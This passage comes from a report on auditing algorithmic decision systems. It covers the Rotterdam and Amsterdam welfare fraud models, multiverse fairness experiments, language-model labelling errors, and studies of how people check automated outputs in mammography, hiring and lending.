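The reporters ran the model on the training records and counted the highest-scoring tenth as flagged. They compared groups in the real records, then scored altered copies in which they had changed one fact for everybody, such as making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in another. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged when only gender changed. For people who had not passed the Dutch language requirement, the ratio was almost two in the real records and still above 1.5 when only that fact changed. Parents' share of the flagged group was about 1.7 times their share of the records, but giving everybody one child raised the flagged share by only 9%. Most of the parents' higher risk came from other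 facts that go with having children, such as a past relationship.

The model was also weak. Rotterdam's evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random. If investigating 100 people at random would uncover 21 violations, investigating 100 people picked by the model would uncover about 32, and about two-thirds of the investigations would find nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure.

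The reporters could show that the model gave higher risk scores to mothers, migrants and young people. They never obtained the outcome labels for individuals, so they could not show whether those groups broke the rules more often or how often the model was wrong about each. Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said that its own tests had produced similar results. The city had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021.

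An investigator who received the file of a flagged 24-year-old could check her bank statements and clear her, but the file would not have shown that the model had learned about people her age from 52 examples. By contrast, any caseworker who had been told how the software stored what she wrote in the comment field could have pointed out, without statistics, that it treated praise and criticism alike.

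### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model in 2019, when a national scandal over childcare benefits came to light. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and had used an algorithm to profile them. Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that a city could do better. The city's caseworkers screened every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The new model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the first screening, so the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which Lighthouse reported with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, says the city expected to save €2.4 million a year.

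Smart Check had 15 inputs, among them an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcode. They chose a type of model that lets staff see which facts raised a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels depended on subjective interpretation. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

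The designers also had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model on four possible measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
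| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the fourth because it considered that measure too focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

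No adjustment could have satisfied every measure. Judging by the figures, 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the city had equalised wrongful flags as a share of each whole group, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a blameless Dutch one (53 divided by 40), because the same number of wrongful flags per hundred applicants would have fallen on fewer blameless people. The labels came from investigations, so the difference between 53% and 40% may reflect where earlier investigators looked.

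The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. By the same measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

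The city also measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the data team reweighted the training files, changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had marked 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If each marked Western file counts as 1.25 cases and each unmarked one as 0.83, the Western group becomes 50 marked and 50 unmarked. Swapping the two weights does the same for the non-Western group. The reweighted data then has no overall link between nationality and being marked that other inputs could carry into the score.

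This worked in the city's tests. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Lighthouse measured that gap, which the city had not examined.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot for the city, took the results as permission to continue, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, disagreed. City staff had first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its objections led them to drop age and use fewer inputs. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications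 were fraudulent. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. But the council was disputing whether the city should score applicants at all, which a bias test does not address.

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and a flag was about as likely to be right as before. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

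Lighthouse attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training files were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Rotterdam's model had a similar imbalance, but Rotterdam picked people by rank, which doesn't change when everyone's score rises. With a fixed cut-off, higher scores mean more people are flagged. If half of the training files and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, the odds behind each score should be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to a probability of about 9%. By the threshold formula, a city that investigates at 9% is acting as though a missed error were ten times as bad as a needless investigation, although Amsterdam had built the model to spare people needless investigations.

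Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce a 22% difference or larger about one time in thirty. De Koning wanted perhaps twelve more months of testing, which would have helped to show whether the bias was real, but applicants would have borne any harm from the testing. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate.

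Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated, and said the council had always said so.

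Amsterdam had prepared its staff better than most organisations. According to the register entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. They had training and written instructions on automation bias. Staff who handled unflagged applications could still refer one for investigation. If an applicant had several addresses because she had stayed with friends after a divorce, an employee who saw this could have cleared her in minutes.

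The same employee could hardly have detected the difference between women and men. At the rates of 10% and 12.2% used above, she would see about ten wrongful flags per hundred men and twelve per hundred women. The city found the caseworkers' own bias by counting, not through the caseworkers' careful reading of every file. A draft letter from the City of Amsterdam to its council describes having a second person check every decision on an application as a safeguard against bias, but that person also sees one file at a time.

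### Which systems get opened

The reporters approached dozens of cities for the earlier investigation, but only Rotterdam handed over its code. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that they received key information there only because officials sent it by mistake. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, still finds limited evidence on how public-sector systems behave once they are in use. Official registers are also incomplete. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December that the Dutch benefits service has not registered an algorithm it has used since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay large sums of childcare benefit. The algorithm is meant to help the service offer these parents support, but the national audit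 office found serious faults in it in 2025 and worried that staff who look for fraud could use what parents disclose.

Reporters also tend to investigate systems that they already have reason to suspect, so three audits that all found serious faults are weak evidence of how common such faults are. Amsterdam is a partial exception because the city opened its files while it was still confident of success. But data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

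Conflicting accounts of the pilot also weaken the comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse's technical account says that Smart Check entirely replaced the first screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's version says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If the technical account is right, the finding that Smart Check did no better than caseworkers relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

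Most audits do not compare the system with human decision-makers, so it is hard to say what should follow from them. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*. If a ban returns the selection to staff, its effect on applicants depends on how staff select. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, describes one of the few attempts to find out. Analysts at the Dutch benefits agency UWV sorted 1,682 of its fraud unit's case files by surname. In the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames accounted for 44% of the files and 74% of the fines, or about 3.6 times as many fines per person as everyone else. These figures are not adjusted for differences in what people had done. The analysts recommended further research,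 but the agency never carried it out, according to the current affairs programme EenVandaag.

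## Experiments that change the design choices and compare the outputs

An audit can show what one system did to the people it scored, but seldom what would have happened if its designers had chosen differently. Amsterdam's reweighting gave a before-and-after comparison of a single choice, but researchers with a dataset and enough computing time can build thousands of versions of a system and run them all on the same people.

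The usual method is multiverse analysis, which psychologists introduced in 2016 after many findings in their field had failed to replicate. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Researchers list the decisions that could have been made differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis once for each remaining combination. This produces a range of answers instead of one. Sometimes the answers all agree, as they did when Linde and colleagues reran a published study which had found that news outlets report more on China in countries that trade more with it. All 144 combinations they tried gave estimates in the same direction as the original, though a few were too uncertain to rule out no relationship.

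### 61,440 versions of one model

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, brought the method to algorithmic fairness. Their models used US census data to predict who has public health insurance, such as Medicaid, among people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 a year. They varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Whether to leave out race, sex, both or neither as inputs | 4 |
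| Which racial groups to keep in the training data | 5 |
| Whether to put numbers on a common scale | 2 |
| Whether and how to group ages into bands | 4 |
| Whether and how to group incomes into bands | 4 |
| How to turn ordered categories into numbers | 2 |
| Which type of model to use | 4 |
| How to divide the records into training and test sets | 4 |
| Where to put the cutoff | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations, and the researchers built and tested every one.

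They measured fairness between racial groups with the equalized odds difference, which compares two rates across the groups: the share of covered people whom the model correctly labels as covered, and the share of uncovered people whom it wrongly labels as covered. If a model finds 80% of the covered people in group A and 70% in group B, and wrongly labels 10% of the uncovered people in A and 30% in B, the gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, and the score is the larger one, 0.2. With more than two groups, the score is the largest gap in either rate between any two of them. A score of 0 means that all groups have the same rates, and a score of 1 means that one group has a rate of 100% where another has 0%. A model that labelled everybody as covered would also score 0, so a good score doesn't show that a model is useful.

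Accuracy ranged from 0.419 to 0.722 across the 61,440 models, while the fairness score covered its full possible range of 0 to 1. The two were only weakly correlated (0.19), so a developer who picked a model for its accuracy would have learned little about its fairness.

The researchers estimated how much of the variation in fairness each decision accounted for. The division into training and test sets accounted for 37.5% by itself, the cutoff for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for another 31.3%. No other decision or combination reached 1%. Leaving race out of the inputs, which many designers would try first, was not among the ten largest effects on its own.

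Developers set some records aside to test the finished model. They can pick these at random, or make sure that both parts contain the same proportion of covered people, of each racial group, or of both. This choice changed how the cutoff affected fairness. One cutoff treated only the lowest-scoring 10% of people as lacking coverage, as an office with a small budget might. It produced the least fair models when developers had balanced the two parts by coverage alone, and on average the fairest ones under every other way of dividing the records, so nobody could have judged that cutoff without knowing which way developers had used.

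Part of this effect probably comes from very small groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If a group has only two covered people in the test set, the model can find only 0%, 50% or 100% of them, and moving one person in or out of the test set can change the score a lot. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five different random seeds and got much the same results, but changing the seed does not make the smallest groups much larger. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that estimates of this kind can also be inaccurate when they come from a second model fitted to the results. Simson and colleagues do not claim that the same decisions would matter most in another task.

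### Twenty-eight tests of an unchanged model

Amsterdam's officials had to choose among several measures of fairness. Simson and colleagues kept the same measure and models, and changed only how they applied the measure. They compared either White people with everyone else or each racial group with every other. They either kept all groups in the test or left out those that the developers had dropped from the training data. They used either the full test set or one of six parts of it, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 tests.

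For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst fairness scores differed by at least 0.9 depending on the test. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the original test and a perfect 0 on another. Simson and colleagues call deliberately choosing a test to get a better score "fairness hacking". A manager who reads in a supplier's brochure that a system scored 0.05 would need to know which groups the supplier compared and whom it left out.

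### Language models that label texts

Many organisations and researchers now have a language model label texts and then count the labels. A benefits office could have a model mark which complaint letters are about delay, then compare two districts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how much the conclusions from such counts depend on the choice of model and prompt. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, collected 13 million labels from 18 models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two sets of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusion as human labels.

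Even the strongest models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. For GPT-4o, this figure is the average of the error rates for two kinds of hypothesis. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, the model's labels showed one in 26.3% of cases. Where the human labels did show one, the model's labels missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed it in 4.3%, a total of 36%. The error rate for the smallest models reached 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

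Some of these errors are slight, since a result counts as wrong even if it only moves from just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance to just outside it. The risk approached 70% for such borderline results but was still substantial for clear ones. The models are also old. Risk fell as models became more capable, so current ones may do better, although each increase in size helped less than the last. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the model in a reanalysis of an earlier experiment on argumentative writing in science. The estimated effect was 0.11 when one model scored the essays and 0.22 when another did.

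Checking labels one at a time would not reliably expose the problem. In one task, Baumann and colleagues found labels that scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Suppose the benefits office has 500 letters from each district, and 100 in each are really about delay. The model labels every letter correctly except for 35 from the second district, which it wrongly marks as about delay. A supervisor who checks a sample will find that about 96.5% of the labels are correct. But the office's report will show delay complaints at 20% in one district and 27% in the other, a difference large enough to pass the usual significance test.

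Prompt wording contributed little to the average risk. The choice between short and detailed prompts, or between prompts with and without examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could explain, which was only about 15% of the total. Yet someone free to choose among the tested models and prompts could produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none.

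The two findings are compatible because an average prompt carries a different risk from one chosen for its result. Suppose an analyst has 20 equally good wordings, each with a 10% chance of producing a false difference. Switching between them doesn't change the risk, so wording explains none of it. But if the errors are independent, an analyst who tries all 20 will find at least one false difference to report with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Searching is less effective in practice because real prompts and models tend to make some of the same mistakes. Even so, with only the seven best models to choose from, an analyst could find a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses where no true difference existed.

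A reader of the final report sees one result and can't tell whether it was the first or the twentieth that the researchers obtained. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis before the model that will run it exists, so that there would be no outputs to search through. Human labels also help. When researchers used only a random sample of 100 texts labelled by people, and no model, the rate of false differences was around 10%.

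### Hiring tasks and compressed models

Studies from 2026 find the same sensitivity when a language model does the screening itself. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote profiles of imaginary candidates and turned each into several résumés that differed in wording, layout and polish but contained the same evidence of competence. Across six set-ups of open models, those that were better at identifying stronger candidates did not judge the same candidate more consistently. Putting the request in each model's chat format improved several models' choices but did not remove the inconsistency.

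*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports tests in which models compared two equally qualified candidates and either had to pick one or could decline to choose. The models selected women more often than men under both rules. For software engineering jobs, they selected White applicants more often than Black applicants when they could decline, but not when they had to pick. A recruiter who receives the chosen name would have no reason to ask whether the software could have declined to choose.

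Other choices concern only how a computer runs a finished model. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept the model, records and threshold fixed and changed the arithmetic. Slightly coarser rounding changed about 40 of one language model's 204,204 decisions and reversed none of the fairness verdicts in the paper's main tests.

Compression, which organisations use to run large models on cheaper hardware, had a much bigger effect. In a task about employment status, a compressed model with 24 billion parameters selected 54% of people, while the full-precision version selected 45%. The compressed version also passed a fairness audit by sex, with a gap of 0.042 between the selection rates for men and women, while the full-precision version failed with a gap of 0.057. The limit was 0.05. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the compressed one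 failed on this gap too. Both original gaps were also so close to the limit that chance could explain the different verdicts. The results therefore don't show that compression made the model fairer, but an engineer trying to save money could have changed the outcome for about one person in eleven without changing the threshold.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

An applicant cares more about whether an equally good version of the model would have cleared her than about the model's average score. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where several models are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. Two models that each predict correctly for 80 people in 100 can disagree on as many as 40 of the 100 if they make their mistakes on different people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025)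 treats this as separate from accuracy, because a correct prediction can still depend on nothing more than a random seed.

In practice, models can disagree much less than in the worst case. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate how likely someone is to return to prison after release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 possible replacements with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a person 91% of the time.

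Models of this type were wrong about roughly 35% of people. If the 78 models had spread their errors as evenly as possible, about 35% of them would have been wrong about each person, and two random models would have disagreed about 46% of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65) and agreed only 54% of the time. Actual agreement was far higher because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people, even though they weighted the facts in the file quite differently.

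Nearly 70% of people received the same prediction from all 78 models. For the other 560 or so, the result depended on which model the prison service adopted. Most of them had scores close to the threshold. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that this kind of disagreement also disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. Compared with a single model of the same type, this cut the share of people wrongly labelled as likely to return from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of returning prisoners whom the system missed from 17% to 31%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is, and choosing a threshold involves the same value judgement.

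### Which choices belong in the comparison

Adding bad options can widen the spread of results. Linde and colleagues describe an analysis with 3.6 billion combinations, which Auspurg criticised in 2025 because most of them were inferior and obscured the sound ones. The same criticism applies to part of the health insurance study. One of its options trains the model on only the two largest racial groups, which discards 27% of the data, and half of the 28 tests exclude any group that the developers had already dropped.

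Simson and colleagues agree that such practices are highly questionable. They included them because published machine learning work contains them, and they wanted to show the consequences. Even so, the percentages don't estimate how real systems behave, because a grid counts every combination equally and real teams choose some far more often than others. Baumann and colleagues' choices are easier to defend, because they took models and prompts from earlier research wherever they could, and searching for a false result still usually worked when they kept only the best models.

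Linde and colleagues recommend sorting the options before running anything. Researchers should compare equally good options together, drop an option if another is clearly better, and analyse the alternatives separately if nobody knows which is better. For the benefits office, five-year and ten-year age bands might be equally good, while counting every uninvestigated application as free of error would be hard to defend. The sorting is open to dispute, and Linde and colleagues struggled to decide whether different machine learning methods counted as equally good. They also point out that a researcher could make an unreliable result look robust by running a million nearly identical versions. They would have independent experts check the list of options first.

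### What a worker can do with one output

A worker with good information of her own may not be swayed by which version of a model produced the score she sees. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications at a selective US university. They trained two models the same way, except that one also learned from an extra year of applications. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. With ten possible scores, small disagreements show up that a yes-or-no prediction would hide. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

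Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data rule out an effect much above one point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an effect of one point would have raised their chances by a quarter.

The officers also had advantages many reviewers lack. They read whole applications, including recommendation letters that the models did not use, and the university treated the score as a rough guide with no cutoff. A caseworker who sees only the word "investigate" has less information to weigh against it. The experiment cannot show whether the officers ignored the score or sensibly discounted small differences in it.

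Because the versions disagree mostly about applications near the threshold, showing her the score and the threshold would give her a rough warning that another reasonable design might have left a borderline application unmarked. But agreement between versions doesn't prove that a mark is right. A thousand models trained to predict medical spending could agree closely about a patient and all underestimate how ill the patient is.

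Showing her every alternative would probably not help. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) cautions that many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can overwhelm people and hide the differences that matter. The people who build or buy the system are better placed to run the comparison and tell her which kinds of cases depend on a debatable choice. They could find the most influential decisions without testing every combination of choices. Simson and colleagues got almost the same estimates for those decisions when they used a random 1% of their results, about 600 models.

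## Experiments on people who check automated outputs

Reviewers at work seldom find out which errors they missed. Experimenters can count missed errors because they use cases with known answers and decide beforehand which of the system's outputs will be wrong. In the standard design, people judge cases with and without the system's output, and the experimenters compare their accuracy. When people do badly on cases where the output was wrong, the experimenters need the unaided judgments to tell whether the output misled people or the cases were hard for everyone.

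People who check outputs can make three kinds of mistake. A caseworker might accept a wrong output, such as a mark caused by a payslip filed twice. She might miss an error in an application the system left unmarked. Or she might reject a correct mark. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of rejecting good advice, in contrast to automation bias. An experiment has to measure all three mistakes to show whether checking does more good than harm, since a reviewer who distrusts every output will catch many errors but also reject many correct results.

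### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A system suggested a category for each one. It was right on the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

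| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These readers had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. All three groups also got nearly one mammogram in five wrong when the suggestion was correct.

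The system was right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall and the very experienced ones about 71%. Someone who accepted every suggestion without checking it would have been right more often than the inexperienced radiologists and about as often as the very experienced ones.

These figures do not carry over directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the researchers simulated the AI, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a new product. The figures also compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, rather than with the same mammograms read unaided, so some of the gap could reflect harder cases.

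*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, read the same cases with marks from a commercial AI product. The set contained 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% with the AI. With the AI, they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images, which fits the idea that people search less when a system has marked nothing.

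Another 14 cases were healthy breasts that the AI had marked as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI and only 21% without it, and the displayed scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the same study, describes a healthy mammogram whose marks carried suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly recalled the woman when they worked alone, and two did so when they saw those low scores. But every reader did the AI round second, and if they were generally recalling fewer women by then, that would also produce more missed cancers and fewer false alarms.

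If the result holds, it is relevant to how suppliers set the threshold for marking an image. The researchers recommend setting it low enough to avoid missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark more easily than they can find an unmarked tumour. Lower thresholds produce more marks, though, and reading took a median of 34 seconds for images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds for images with none.

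The size of the effect varies between studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan experiment followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. Experiments that plant many errors provide little evidence about a system's effect on ordinary cases. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used examinations of 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and found that radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with a commercial system than without it.

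### Recruiters and better software

People have less reason to check a system that is usually right. Dell'Acqua presents a simple model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter checks a recommendation only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds the effort of checking, expressed as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. Suppose that fraction is 10%. If each recommendation has a 12% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks them all and, in the model, gets every decision right. If a better tool cuts the chance to 8%, the recruiter checks none and gets 8% of decisions wrong.

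To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so each one had a correct answer, and the recruiters had to judge only that ability. They reviewed the first four without help. Most then received recommendations from one of three tools and were told how accurate it was. The next eight applications were practice with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The figures below combine the paper's adjusted estimates of each tool's effect with the average for recruiters who had no tool.

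| Tool | Tool's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| "Bad AI" | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| "Good AI" | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| "Perfect prediction" | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool scored one percentage point higher than those with the better one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). The paper's claim that better AI led to worse decisions depends on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence, and the difference on that scale was of borderline statistical significance. The effect on time was clearer. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about ten seconds more on each application, while those with the better tool spent about as long as recruiters with no tool. So the warning that a tool was often wrong seems to have made people work harder, which is a narrower finding than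 the claim that good tools make people lazy.

In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though the difference was not significant. Popular accounts have said that they made worse decisions, including a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

A larger loss, from rejecting correct recommendations, gets less attention. Recruiters with the 85% tool were right 74.4% of the time, and would have gained more than ten percentage points by accepting every recommendation. They must have overturned about ten or eleven more correct recommendations than wrong ones in every hundred. Even when Dell'Acqua told recruiters that a tool was right more than 99% of the time, they rejected about 15% of its recommendations. The model leaves out this kind of mistake because it assumes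 that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer, but unaided recruiters found it only 72% of the time.

### Overseers who could see the bias

Most of these experiments plant errors in individual cases. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, instead planted something closer to a design error and tested whether people would correct it. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted how well a job applicant would work or how much a borrower would repay. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and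 it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with a model which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade, so participants could see when being a man had raised it.

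The warning had little effect. Participants followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. Participants' own preferences for certain types of applicant affected their choices just as much with a model as without one.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when a model graded one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. This probably reduced the effect of the generic model's bias a good deal, but participants ignored the fair model's advice just as often. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation.

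The overseers in this study had the information and the power to override, but they may have lacked a reason to use them against the bias. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic model fitted the applicants' results better than the fair one did (though nobody tested either model on new people). In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. An employer that expects its staff to correct for discrimination would have to tell them so and accept that the applicants they choose may perform less well.

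Overseers can also add their own errors and biases, and Gaube and colleagues cite Green and Chen's 2019 research on risk scores as evidence. Individual risk scores are hard to check, because a single outcome cannot prove a forecast of 30% wrong. In the experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants made their own prediction of risk and could then see an algorithm's. In the group that received advice on every case, the algorithm's prediction was more accurate than the participant's first one in 42% of cases. To benefit from the advice, participants had to recognise those cases. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviews such research and concludes that people cannot reliably perform the oversight governments ask of them.

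### People and AI compared with the better of the two alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

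They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If people's scores typically vary by ten points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When the person and the AI are about equally good, the second comparison makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is, because luck tends to inflate the higher of two noisy scores.

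Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
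| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on the bird and fake-review tasks. People who knew birds well enough to outperform it could also tell when it was wrong, and their decisions removed most of its errors. On fake reviews, people did little better than chance on their own, so they had no good basis for disagreeing with the AI. This is the clearest evidence that human checking can work, but it also suggests that checking will fail when people are poor at the task themselves.

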